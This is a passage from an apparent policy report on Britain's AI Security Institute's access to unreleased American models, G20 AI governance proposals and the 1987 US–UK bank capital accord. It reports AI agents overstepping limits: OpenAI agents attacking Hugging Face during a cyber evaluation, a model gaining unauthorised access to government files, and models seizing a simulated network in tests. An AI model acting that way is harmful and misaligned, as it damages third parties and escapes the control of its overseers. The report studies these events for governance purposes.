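| Mythos 5.1, Anthropic (1 September) | No | De Zoete's letter. Neither side appears to have announced later access. |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI (September) | Yes | De Zoete's letter |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna, OpenAI (22 September) | Unclear | Press reports linked them to the request, but no named official has confirmed this |
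| Gemini 4 Argon, Google | AISI was testing it by 12 October | Narayan's speech |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI | Unclear | AISI published test results on 1 December without making the timing public in press accounts |

The results published on 1 December are the best evidence that AISI has had deep access to a recent American model since the dispute. The institute tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra with their safeguards disabled, which ordinary customers cannot do. The tests used Zero Energy, a new simulated company network that AISI had built with the American security firm SpecterOps. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that both models took control of the network's research section in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed each time. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and cost $168 in computing.

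The network was easier to attack than a well-run company's would be. It had no human defenders, some Windows protections were off, and a mistake in the router settings gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Even so, the institute had spent five months preparing the test, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it. AISI planned to test models from other companies next, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Its Zero Energy results so far show cooperation with OpenAI but provide no information about Anthropic.

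AISI still depends on voluntary agreements with the developers. The government has announced no deadline for giving AISI a model, no minimum testing period and no procedure for handling a new American objection. On 30 November Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He did not announce that they must accept this help.

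### The American case for going first

The American official told Politico that the government made the request because it wanted to review new models and secure American systems before allies received them. A model that is good at finding software flaws can help defenders as well as attackers. If American agencies use it first, they can repair some of the flaws it finds before anyone else can exploit them.

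This is a good argument for delaying a wide release, but a weaker one for keeping a model from AISI. The institute is a government body in a country that already shares highly sensitive intelligence with the United States. In the remarks Politico published, the official did not accuse the institute of leaking or misusing a model.

Giving a model to another tester still carries some risk. Each new copy or connection is another possible target for thieves, and tests can go wrong, as in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. On 1 October the AI Security Institute (AISI) described security changes it had made to its own testing and acknowledged that work remained. Washington could reasonably have asked AISI to meet a security standard before receiving the most dangerous models, but making AISI wait for American agencies to finish does not improve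 its security.

The official also said that reviewing models in the United States first had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". AISI's early access to Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra casts doubt on this claim. It could still be true if American agencies reviewed each of those models before AISI did and left AISI enough time before launch. Otherwise, the policy was newer or less consistent than the official suggested.

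The first part of the official's explanation, "because they're American companies", concerns control more than security. Washington may have wanted to establish that it decides who sees an American model and when. That would also explain why it asked two companies at once, without publicly identifying a fault in any particular model.

Early access has some value, but the advantage does not last long. AISI found that the leading open-weight models had cyber abilities similar to those of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. Repairs can take weeks, so a government can make good use of seeing a model a month early. Narayan said a British monitoring service had cut the time needed to fix known weaknesses in government systems from 50 days to eight. British hospitals and power companies need early warning for the same reason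 American ones do, and they often use the same software.

### The British case for early access

The British government answered that AI risks "do not stop at national borders and no country can tackle them alone". Events that autumn supported the claim that the risks cross borders. In September the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to files on a government website. The Jakarta Post reported that attackers later used AI against the Canadian government and the European Commission. Burnham said that an attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions had probably involved AI tools too, though the investigation was not finished.

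Shared risk does not by itself give Britain a right to test every model. Under the division of labour outlined at Bletchley, testing was mainly the job of the developer's home country. If CAISI had examined Mythos 5.1 thoroughly and shared its findings, British officials might have had most of what they needed without access to the model.

But Britain would then have to trust results it could not check, from a smaller institute that had stopped publishing its assessments. Given the conflicting results for o1, a second team would have been useful even if CAISI had been stronger.

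British officials can also act more easily on findings made by a British team. The NCSC had helped to review the design of the simulated network used in the Zero Energy test, and after the test it told organisations to revisit their risk assessments. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, warned that the result did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation, according to Help Net Security. A less informed agency might have dismissed the test or caused unnecessary alarm.

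British officials also worried about the economic damage if the country fell behind in access to the best models, Minval Politika reported, and Burnham was presenting AISI as the basis of a British role between the larger powers. These motives don't make the security argument wrong, but they help explain why ministers described an interruption of a few weeks so cautiously. Admitting the loss of access would have weakened the institute's main attraction for other governments.

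On balance, the American argument justifies a short delay for particular models with dangerous abilities, if officials say how long it will last, but not an open-ended rule that allied testers come second. Britain makes a strong case for the need for reliable information before release but does not establish that AISI must always receive every model at the same time as the Americans.

### A written access agreement

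The least disruptive remedy would be to put AISI's access in writing. An agreement with a developer could state how long before release AISI receives a model, whether it gets a version without safeguards, which internal documents it receives, and who may see the results. The agreement could also require the developer to warn AISI before withholding a model and to explain why. In September Anthropic gave AISI no explanation for withholding Mythos 5.1, according to Bloomberg reporting carried by Business Standard.

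Such an agreement would reduce misunderstandings with companies, but it would not bind the White House. If American officials asked for a delay, most developers would probably put good relations with their own government ahead of a promise to a British institute.

Britain could instead seek an agreement with Washington. The simplest version would let both institutes begin testing on the same day. If the American government wanted to test first, it would have a fixed number of days, after which AISI would receive the model automatically. A memorandum could set these terms, but the suspension of the Technology Prosperity Deal shows how little such a document can guarantee. Congress cut off British access to nuclear secrets in 1946 despite wartime agreements between the two countries' leaders.

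In Lutnick's June letter to Anthropic, Commerce removed the licence requirement for a list of named organisations. A firmer option would be to give AISI a standing authorisation of the same kind, so that developers could share restricted models with it without fear of breaking export law. Commerce could still withdraw the authorisation at any time, but only by a formal decision that British ministers could see and challenge, which is harder than privately calling two companies.

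### A legal duty on companies

AISI struggled to get access to some models long before Washington intervened. In 2024 the Commons science committee reported that some developers had not given AISI access for testing before release, as Rowe described in *MPs on AI*. The committee asked the next government to name any companies that had refused. Since then, MPs have repeatedly pressed ministers to consider making access compulsory. Asked about mandatory testing in October 2025, Narayan said in a written answer that AISI worked with developers voluntarily.

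In May 2026 the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds said AISI's early analysis had not prevented xAI's Grok from producing more than 3 million sexualised images, and she pointed to growing calls for mandatory vetting. According to Westminster Brief, ministers replied that existing rules already covered AI where people used it. On 4 September the science committee's chair asked the government whether voluntary commitments were enough or companies needed statutory duties (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Narayan (2026) told Byrne on 23 September that the "full range of potential interventions" remained under consideration.

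Dodds's example shows that a duty to submit models for testing would not be enough to prevent that sort of harm. AISI could test a model, find that it readily produced abusive images and still have no way to stop its release. To protect the public, a law would also have to let a regulator demand changes to a model or keep it off the British market. That would make AISI, a research institute, more like a licensing body, or require it to work alongside one.

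As a remedy for the September dispute, a British law would work best against an informal American request. A developer with a legal duty in Britain could tell the White House that it had to let AISI test the model or postpone its British launch. American officials would then have to decide whether the delay was worth the cost to an American company. If they used export controls, the company would face conflicting laws and would almost certainly obey the American one.

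Another gap is that a duty to test models before selling them in Britain would not have covered Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic did not offer there. Parliament could write a broader law that applied to any frontier developer doing business in the country, whichever models it sold there. American companies would probably resist handing over a product they did not sell in Britain, and Washington already objects to foreign rules on its technology firms. Google DeepMind, which is based in London, would find such a law hardest to avoid, but its cooperation was not the main problem in September.

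A duty would therefore be more useful against reluctant companies than against an unwilling American government. Even a limited law would strengthen AISI's position in ordinary negotiations, because developers could no longer treat testing as a favour.

### Work that needs no early access

AISI could also depend less on unreleased models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest it should help build a British industry of companies that test and certify AI systems. AISI would develop its Inspect software into a common tool for these companies and help define what the government should require of anyone testing AI for critical infrastructure. The UK Accreditation Service could then certify the firms that met those requirements. Ministers have already set up an £11 million fund for new testing technology and estimated that the industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030.

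This would give AISI influence over buyers, who can refuse a product even when a regulator cannot block it. But AISI currently does security research, so ministers would have to widen its mandate. Certification could also take scarce technical staff from that research, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against spreading those staff too thinly.

They also recommend long-term research on problems that still lack good methods, such as identifying AI agents and tracing their actions. ARIA, the British agency that funds high-risk research, could be a partner. Other governments would need the results whichever country's models they used, and AISI could make progress without a new model every few weeks.

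Testing open-weight models is another substitute. AISI can download them, remove their safeguards and study them for as long as it likes, without asking Washington or a company. Given the lag of four to seven months that AISI measured, British defenders can also use these models to learn what criminals will soon be able to run on their own computers. But testing them would not reveal an ability that has just appeared in a closed model, which is what officials feared missing with Mythos 5.1.

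A frontier model built in Britain would remove more of the dependence, but the country is not close to having one from a company it controls. The minister who answered peers in June pointed to £1.6 billion of public money for domestic AI companies and hardware. Microsoft has pledged to invest almost 14 times as much in Britain. The public money can support useful British firms, but it is unlikely to produce a rival to OpenAI or Anthropic soon.

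Britain could pursue several of these remedies together, starting with a standing American authorisation. That would do most to prevent a repeat of September, and the government could ask for it without waiting for legislation. Research and tests of open models would keep AISI useful if Washington refused. The October Budget added £500 million for a group of programmes that includes frontier AI testing, cyber defences and protection for schools, hospitals and councils, so AISI may be able to expand its research and open-model testing without giving up its tests of unreleased models.

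## Competing plans for wider rules: the G20 compact, Pax Silica and the US–China channel

After the dispute over unreleased models, Andy Burnham sought agreement among the G20 on rules for frontier AI. Britain chairs the group in 2027, and he wants its members (19 countries, the EU and the African Union) to sign a "Manchester Compact" that November. The United States had already persuaded the same governments to endorse a much lighter approach. It was also building Pax Silica, a smaller coalition on AI supply chains, and discussing with China how the two countries could warn each other about AI accidents.

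| Plan | Members | Subject | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manchester Compact | Britain wants the whole G20 | Control of frontier AI, openness about risks, outside checks | Four principles, with the form still undecided |
| Carolina Principles | The whole G20, according to Washington | Light regulation of new technologies, mostly by national governments | Ministers endorsed them in September, and leaders were due to consider them in December |
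| San Francisco Declaration | The US and nine Pax Silica partners, including Britain | Security of the supply chains behind AI | Signed in November |
| Incident channel | The US and China | Warnings about serious AI incidents | Not yet working in mid-November |

### The Manchester Compact

Burnham told the UN in September that he would put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency. Just before the meeting, he said that Britain could be an "honest broker" because of the expertise of the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the country's relationships with the EU, the United States and China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*).

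This changed the original public plan. When Keir Starmer confirmed in November 2025 that Britain would host the summit, the UK government's *Growth and opportunity set to be at the heart of UK-hosted G20* promised growth, trade and investment and did not mention AI. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary until the summer of 2026, said ministers had discussed a focus on AI before Burnham took office, according to the Greek outlet Enikos, summarising a Politico report.

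On 30 November Burnham gave a committee of MPs four principles for the compact, which 10 Downing Street then published:

- Human control: AI systems do what people want, and people can tell when one is going wrong and step in.
- Transparency: developers tell governments and the public what they know about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent verification: outside experts can check whether developers are managing those risks.
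- Maximising benefits: AI serves science, medicine and the public, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Washington would probably find transparency the easiest to accept, since Trump's AI task force had already told developers in October to report security incidents. Verification is harder because outside experts would need access to a company's models, staff and records. Almost any government can agree that humans should stay in control, but a usable rule would have to specify which decisions a person must approve and who checks compliance. The promise of benefits may matter most to poorer members, which often care more about access to AI than about its dangers.

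Some in the industry already support much of this. In November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed legislation based on risk assessments, testing, audits and independent evaluators, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

Burnham's model is the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis. He told the UN that small working groups drew up principles, which each country then applied at home, according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU* (2026). When Britain last hosted the summit, in 2009, leaders pledged an extra $1.1 trillion for the world economy, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit*.

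The comparison with 2008 makes the job look easier than it is. Banks were failing in several countries at once then, so most governments wanted to act quickly. Much of the harm that worries Burnham is still a forecast, and the United States, which has the most influence over frontier developers, also has the most to lose by slowing them down.

### The letter behind the four principles

AISI published *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), by its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, on the day Burnham spoke to MPs. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. They saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global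 action*.

Their main concern was recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system develops a more capable system, which then develops the next. The fullest press account of their evidence, in the business magazine Inc. Russia, relies heavily on figures from two companies. At Anthropic, AI models did most of the work on 26% of research tasks in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. At OpenAI, the average researcher's agents did the equivalent of almost six eight-hour working days of work each day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. Anthropic had not yet seen a model developed entirely without people.

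These figures show rapid adoption, but they are weaker evidence of how fast research is advancing. Six days' worth of work by agents may include failed experiments and code that somebody has to rewrite. The companies also measured themselves, and they benefit when investors think their models are improving quickly. De Zoete and Burnikell acknowledged that many of the figures came from developers. They added that shortages of computing power and new training data could slow progress, as could the models' difficulty interpreting ambiguous results.

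The letter was also written for a political occasion. Enikos reported that, according to one of Politico's sources, Burnham had asked the institute to set out its strongest concerns in time for the hearing. That is a reason to read the letter as a case for action, although the directors included evidence against their own forecast.

Their argument applies even if research is not fully automated. If AI agents write more code and run more experiments than people can review, companies will have to use other AI systems to check the work. A fault that those systems miss could affect the next generation of models.

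The directors also warned that companies were using their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, and might never release some. AISI's access agreements with developers are mainly for testing models before launch, so its testers may never see a model that stays inside the company. Burnham's principle of independent verification would have to cover these internal models to address the danger described in the letter.

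AISI planned to publish draft voluntary standards on monitoring advanced models, being open about automated research, and managing risk. Burnham wanted them ready for discussion before the G20 leaders met in Miami in December.

### A year to reach agreement

G20 leaders will meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027. Burnham admitted to MPs that the world could not wait that long for safeguards, but the G20's usual timetable makes it hard to move quickly. Jonathan Black, a former G20 negotiator for British prime ministers, told Politico that officials normally work out what a summit might agree at meetings in December or January and again in March.

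Enikos reported that some in government therefore favour a two-stage approach. Governments would first support technical standards, many already under discussion, that the companies could largely police themselves. A formal agreement on regulation would come later, and the United States, China or both would probably resist it. The first stage is more realistic, but it leaves the companies checking their own compliance, the weakness AISI identified in its letter.

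Even the first stage may take longer than Burnham hopes. Andrew Strait, who led AISI's work on societal resilience until August, thought finished standards would take years and expected something less than that.

Some in Westminster also doubted how well Burnham had prepared. Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who chairs a cross-party group on AI, said the four principles needed much more work. One person familiar with the preparations told Politico that Burnham's team was still writing the principles the weekend before the hearing. A Labour MP called the government's approach a mess and said neither Beijing nor Washington knew what Britain wanted from the G20. Burnham's allies denied that he had simply needed an announcement for the hearing.

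Rough principles are not necessarily a serious problem a year before a summit, because negotiators will rewrite them anyway. The Labour MP's complaint is more serious, because American officials are unlikely to make concessions until they know whether Britain wants a shared test, a public promise by companies or a treaty, each of which would need a different negotiation.

In early December, before the Miami summit, British officials expected Burnham to speak publicly about AI there, but not a separate session on it. Trump had invited Russia, and the officials thought the war in Ukraine would dominate. They planned to promote the four principles in private meetings. Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, had reported in July that Washington had cut back the G20 agenda and saw the summit largely as a chance for Trump to meet Chinese President Xi Jinping.

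### What Washington wants from the G20

Before G20 ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 September, a White House official said the United States would urge them not to create new bodies to oversee AI. Stan (2026) reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* that Canada had signalled it would argue for a balance between innovation and public safety. Stan noted that Washington was opposing the institutions that might write rules but proposing no rules of its own.

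The next day, the ministers approved an American framework called the Carolina Principles. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said every G20 member endorsed it, including China and Russia. According to Eastland's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*, the framework urges countries to avoid new regulatory bodies for AI.

The published text is milder. It does not mention AI by name or tell governments not to create new bodies. In *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (G20, 2026), ministers said they aimed to use each industry's existing rules where appropriate and to write new ones only for problems that current law cannot handle. They also wanted governments to consider what people lose when a useful technology arrives late. They said international cooperation should be voluntary and members should preserve "national sovereignty in the governance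 of emerging technologies".

American negotiators may have dropped an explicit ban on new bodies to get everyone's agreement, or they may have thought the wording on sovereignty was enough. Either way, Britain has some room to pursue its compact. Burnham can argue that AI systems able to build their successors are the kind of new problem that existing laws do not cover. The principles also support international standards, and he plans to start there.

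A common system of checks would be much harder to reconcile with the G20 ministers' September statement, in which they said they aimed to build "our own sovereign policy frameworks" informed by the Carolina Principles. Less than three weeks later, Burnham called for a single set of global principles and standards. Britain can defend both positions if countries apply common standards through their own laws, but American officials can cite the statement against anything that looks like an international regulator.

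Leaders were due to formally adopt the Carolina Principles in Miami, at the meeting where Burnham was to take over the presidency. He would begin campaigning for stronger safeguards just after the group had approved a document that favours lighter ones.

The ministerial statement also covered subjects such as technical training, intellectual property and supply chains, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026). This breadth helps explain how Lutnick won consensus, since most members could find something they wanted.

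Some differences remained despite the agreement. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, supported innovation at the meeting but warned about attacks by uncontrolled models and called for close international coordination. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis also raised the need for international standards and oversight, according to InfoCom's *Συναίνεση του G20 σε αμερικανικό πλαίσιο για πιο ευέλικτους κανόνες ΤΝ* (2026). Nvidia's Jensen Huang, by contrast, told reporters that governments should regulate actual harm, not hypothetical harm.

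Trump has been blunter than the text his officials negotiated. In September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) contrasted this remark with Burnham's warning.

G20 members could go ahead without the United States. In November 2025, they adopted a leaders' declaration in Johannesburg despite a US boycott and Washington's opposition to its language on climate change, as Dawn's *G20 nations adopt declaration without US input* reported. Doing the same for frontier AI would achieve much less, because countries can cut their own emissions without American consent but would need it to inspect a model on a server in California.

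American consent does not guarantee consensus either. The host decides whom to invite, and Washington left South Africa out of a 2026 meeting of G20 finance ministers. China then declined to endorse parts of that meeting's statement, according to iDNES.cz's *Washington doporučil zemím G20 další cla. Zúčastnili se i Musk a Zuckerberg*. Britain will host in 2027, so it can at least invite every country whose signature it wants.

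### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

Pax Silica is an American-led effort to secure the supply chains behind AI. The State Department launched it in December 2025 with partners including Japan, South Korea, Australia, Singapore and Israel. On 15 November 2026 the department announced that ten countries had signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. According to VOA, the signatories were the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates.

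The signatories said they would work together to stop the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. They also want to protect the ports, power supplies, communications and computer networks that AI depends on. The declaration proposes five working groups.

None of this sets a standard for how a model should behave or who should test it. The declaration could still affect companies in other countries, because governments that share a view of smuggling may start to require the same checks on buyers. A data centre outside the group might then have to meet those requirements to get chips from a member country. The United States spread its bank reporting rules through this kind of conditional access. This depends on whether the governments turn the declaration into export and purchasing rules, and most of the export controls that matter are American.

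The ten signatories did not include Taiwan, which makes most of the world's most advanced chips, or the Netherlands, home of ASML, which builds the machines that print those chips' finest patterns. No other EU member signed, and neither did two of the Five Eyes countries, Canada and New Zealand. Some of those missing may join later.

Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning responded that the technology should benefit all humanity. She said China opposed dividing countries along ideological lines and forming exclusive groups. The State Department had said at the launch that it wanted to reduce dependence on suppliers that could pressure other countries, and did not intend to isolate anyone.

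China has some reason to see itself as the target. The signatories promised coordinated action against "non-market policies and practices", a phrase American officials have long used about Chinese subsidies. The same phrase appears in the finance ministers' statement, which China refused to endorse in full. But governments that want to stop chip smuggling to China could hardly design the controls with Beijing's help.

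The declaration weakens Burnham's claim to be an honest broker, because Britain signed it two weeks before he asked the whole G20, including China, to support his compact. But China may still cooperate. It endorsed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, about two weeks after Washington tightened its controls on AI chips, so it has kept AI safety separate from chip controls before. The bigger obstacle is probably access for inspectors, which the Bletchley text did not require.

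### A direct channel between Washington and Beijing

In September, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, discussed an emergency system for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. It is meant to stop an accident or misunderstanding from becoming a national security crisis.

If an American company's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company's computers, much as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Chinese officials might think Washington had ordered the attack. A quick message explaining what had happened and how to block the agents could prevent retaliation. But American officials would have to learn about the incident quickly, decide it was serious enough to report, and admit to a rival that something had gone wrong, and Chinese officials would have to believe them.

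VOA, citing Reuters, reported that the system was not yet operating in mid-November and that the two governments still relied mostly on direct contact between senior officials. Bessent said the governments would use that month's Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen to work out how to send warnings and how to share ways of testing advanced AI. Trump and Xi were due to hold their third meeting of the year there.

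Even a working US–China channel would leave Britain dependent on what Washington chose to pass on. An incident that began in China could reach British hospitals or banks as easily as American ones, but China would have no duty to warn Britain. American officials would probably share an urgent warning through the Five Eyes agencies, though they might be slower if the incident involved an American company's unreleased model.

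The talks on testing could affect Britain more. If American and Chinese experts agreed on how to test for a dangerous ability, their method would strongly influence testing elsewhere. AISI is not part of these talks. It could have some influence through its joint work with the American institute, but only if the White House lets that institute take part.

Britain would also gain from a US–China channel it did not control. A crisis between the two powers over a runaway AI system would harm their allies too, and a small group can act faster than 20 governments. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, and France and Britain added their own links to Moscow later in the decade. Britain could seek a similar link to Beijing for AI incidents without waiting for the Manchester summit.

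### Britain's other partners

Britain has also made agreements on AI with Canada, Norway and the EU. In June 2025, it set up a partnership between AISI and the Canadian institute and signed a memorandum with the Canadian AI company Cohere, according to *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* (Shamir and Khullar, 2025). Britain's Digital Partnership with the EU is due to begin early in 2027. On 30 November, Burnham said he would also open AISI's expertise to other countries.

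These partners can pool staff and methods, and Canada has its own developer, Cohere. But none of them can supply the leading American models, and AISI's contracts with developers limit what it can share with them.

The EU is potentially the most useful of the three because it has legal powers that Britain lacks. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand information about general-purpose models on the European market and obtain access to evaluate them. British testers know more about examining frontier models than most of their European colleagues. A joint arrangement could combine British expertise with the EU's legal powers, but American officials who already object to European technology law might then object to AISI as well.

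### Who should write the rules

Supporters of alliance-first rules want the United States and its partners to secure their lead before they bargain with China. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, argues for a version of this approach. It recommends that Washington extend its lead to gain time for managing the risks and more leverage in negotiations, while preparing for talks and developing ways to verify agreements between governments that do not trust each other.

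The recommendations were a response to employees of AI companies who had called on governments to "pace" frontier development. If slowing down became necessary, the first step would be to define the point at which automated AI research posed severe risks. Companies that passed it would have incentives to move people and computing power from the riskiest work to making AI safer or spreading the benefits of existing models. The Institute for Progress's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, the fuller report behind the recommendations, also warns that a political backlash could produce badly designed measures such as broad bans on data centres.

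A small group of allies can move quickly, as the Five Eyes cyber agencies have shown. The strongest objection is that a lead may not produce a bargain with China. China has reason to catch up before it accepts limits, and the United States has less reason to slow down while it is ahead. The lead could also be short, since AISI found that open-weight models were quickly catching up in cyber abilities. Britain faces a further problem because Washington decides who shares the lead.

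Others want rules that apply to everyone from the start. In September Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, wrote to Burnham and the heads of the UN and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, to call for a treaty on the safe development of superintelligence. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* reported that he wanted regulation and did not ask for a ban on innovation. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) went further and urged Britain to lead talks on an international prohibition, with AISI as the regulator at home. A retiring member of the House of Lords, writing for the defence institute RUSI, compared the danger from superintelligent AI to that of nuclear war.

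The case for a universal rule is strong in principle, because if one uncontrolled system could harm every country, a rule that leaves out any capable developer may fail. But a government would be foolish to stop its own companies if it could not tell whether a rival had stopped too. The partial nuclear test ban of 1963 covered explosions that other countries could detect from a distance but not underground tests, partly because the powers could not agree on inspections. AI training is more like the underground tests, because outsiders can see large data centres but cannot easily see what runs inside them. A treaty would need verification methods that Fist and colleagues say governments still have to develop, as well as the consent of an American administration that rejects global governance of AI.

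A coalition of middle powers could start sooner. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, published after the Paris summit, proposed that Britain and the EU form an "AI risk management bloc". The bloc would draw on British expertise and the code of practice the EU was then writing for general-purpose models. Shamir and Khullar were disappointed that the G7 had not done more in 2025, since it had earlier produced a voluntary code of conduct and leading AI companies had agreed to report on it. The G7 includes several middle powers, but it also includes the United States, so a coalition built there could not easily go further than Washington would accept. Burnham's plan also draws on the idea of a middle-power coalition. One person involved told Politico that the compact would be a huge victory for middle powers if it succeeded.

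RUSI's commentary conceded the main objection, that neither Britain nor the EU can solve the problem alone. Like a British testing law, conditions on selling a model would not cover one that a company used only inside an American laboratory. A developer might also delay its products in countries that set such conditions, which would hurt businesses there.

A coalition would have the most influence over what its members can decide themselves, such as what they buy, how they test it and when suppliers must report an incident. If Britain, Canada and the EU wrote the same reporting rule into public contracts, an American developer would probably find it simpler to follow one procedure everywhere. Burnham could begin that work in January without agreement from Trump or Xi. He would still need both leaders to agree to his principle of human control, because the research that worries AISI takes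 place mainly inside American companies, and their Chinese rivals would have to accept the same limits.

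## Two earlier US–UK agreements: bank capital and nuclear weapons

In January 1987 American and British regulators proposed a common rule on how much capital banks must hold. Eighteen months later the main financial powers adopted a version of it, and more than 100 countries eventually followed. In 1958 the two governments made a binding agreement to share nuclear weapon designs. It is still in force, and no other country has joined it. The two cases help to show when a US–UK arrangement becomes an international rule, and how likely that is for AI.

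### Why regulators wanted a common minimum

A bank's capital is roughly the money its shareholders have put in plus the profits it has kept. When borrowers default, capital absorbs the losses first, and depositors are at risk only once it runs out. Shareholders usually prefer the bank to hold less capital, because deposits are a cheaper way to fund the same loans. Governments also insure deposits and tend to rescue large banks. Oatley's *The Dilemmas of International Financial Regulation* explains that this safety net encourages banks to take more risk, so governments set a minimum level of capital to limit that risk.

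Bank capital became an urgent issue in the United States after the Latin American debt crisis of the early 1980s. The nine largest American banks had lent the equivalent of 140% of their capital to Mexico, Argentina and Brazil, which could not keep up payments. Congress agreed to give the International Monetary Fund $8.4 billion to help debtor countries, but in return wanted American banks to hold more capital. The banks objected that Japanese rivals, which held much less, would undercut them. Congress then tied the tougher requirements to an international agreement.

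*Resolving the regulator's dilemma* (Kapstein, 1989) describes American regulators as torn between keeping banks safe and keeping them competitive. A regulator that raised capital requirements on its own would make its banks safer but less competitive abroad.

The obvious place to settle this was the Basel Committee, where bank supervisors from a dozen rich countries had met since the 1970s, but it had made slow progress. In January 1986 US supervisors published their own proposal, and US banks protested again. That autumn the supervisors began talks with the Bank of England outside the committee.

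The Bank of England had its own reasons to join them, according to *Preference Formation, Negotiations and Implementation* (Tamura, 2005). It was reforming London's financial markets and wanted a way to deal with the growing number of obligations that did not appear on banks' balance sheets. It also objected to a capital standard taking shape in the European Community, and an alliance with Washington would help counter it. British banks, like American ones, were also losing business to Japanese banks.

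### The proposal of January 1987

The regulators published their plan on 8 January 1987, after about three months of talks. They had to decide how to measure the risk of a bank's assets and what to count as capital.

The regulators gave each asset one of five weights, from 0% for cash to 100% for an ordinary company loan. The simplest rule, comparing capital with total assets, would have required as much capital for a government bond as for a loan to a new company, leaving banks little reason to hold the bond. The regulators also covered promises that might turn into loans. Under the Bank of England's *Agreed proposal of the United States Federal Banking Supervisory Authorities* (1987), if a bank had promised to lend a company money at any time over the next six years, half the amount would count as already lent.

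Banks could count all their ordinary shares and retained profits as "primary capital", along with a limited amount of some preferred shares and permanent debt. They could not count unrealised gains on long-term investments. This was a serious problem for Japanese banks, which had large gains of this kind on shares in other companies.

The plan was unfinished in several places. Two of the three American agencies involved, including the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), disagreed in a footnote with the treatment of long-term government debt. Britain kept a special weight for claims on firms in its own money market. The regulators promised to publish a minimum ratio but did not say what it would be.

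Even so, Federal Reserve chairman Paul Volcker called the plan a "breakthrough", Time reported. Ian Stewart, a British Treasury minister, presented it to MPs as an advance towards international standards, according to Hansard's *International banking supervision*.

### How Japan came to accept the rule

Neither government publicly threatened foreign banks. The Bank of England's *Convergence of capital adequacy in the UK and US* (1987) expressed hope that Japan and others would follow, and in December 1987 the FDIC described the plan as applying only to American and British banks. But the Bank of England's notice also said the minimum would apply to "all banks in both countries", which could include local subsidiaries of foreign banks.

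Tamura found that Japanese bankers saw the plan as a real threat to shut them out of New York and London, which would have been disastrous for their international business. They thought the Americans and British mainly wanted to slow Japanese banks' growth, but felt their only choice was to negotiate better terms.

Japan had some bargaining power because its banks made more than a third of international loans and included seven of the world's ten largest. A rule that left them out would not have answered the American banks' complaint. In June 1987 William Taylor of the Federal Reserve led a delegation to Japan, where finance ministry officials showed the Americans that the formula ranked British banks strongest and Japanese banks weakest. Yet the credit rating agency Moody's gave nine Japanese banks its top grade and rated BankAmerica as a speculative investment. The Americans dropped their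 blanket opposition to counting unrealised gains as capital.

The Japanese asked to count 70% of those gains. In September the three countries settled on 45%, roughly what a Japanese bank would have kept after tax if it had sold the shares. To accommodate this, negotiators divided capital into two tiers. The first consisted of a bank's own shares and retained profits, and the second of weaker forms of capital, including the Japanese gains.

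The finance ministry also had a domestic reason to accept. Its officials had been trying with little success to make Japanese banks hold more capital, and the talks in Basel gave them more leverage. They told bankers to expect severe terms and encouraged them to raise money early.

The Basel Committee published a draft accord in December 1987, and the central bank governors approved the final version the following July. The accord required internationally active banks to hold capital worth at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets. The committee's chairman later said its members had set that figure "by the seat of the pants". The figure was close to what the stronger banks already held.

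A small example shows how the ratio works. Suppose a bank has £1,000 million of assets and £40 million of capital.

| Asset | Amount | Risk weight | Risk-weighted amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonds of rich-country governments | £300 million | 0% | £0 |
| Loans to rich-country banks | £200 million | 20% | £40 million |
| Home mortgages | £200 million | 50% | £100 million |
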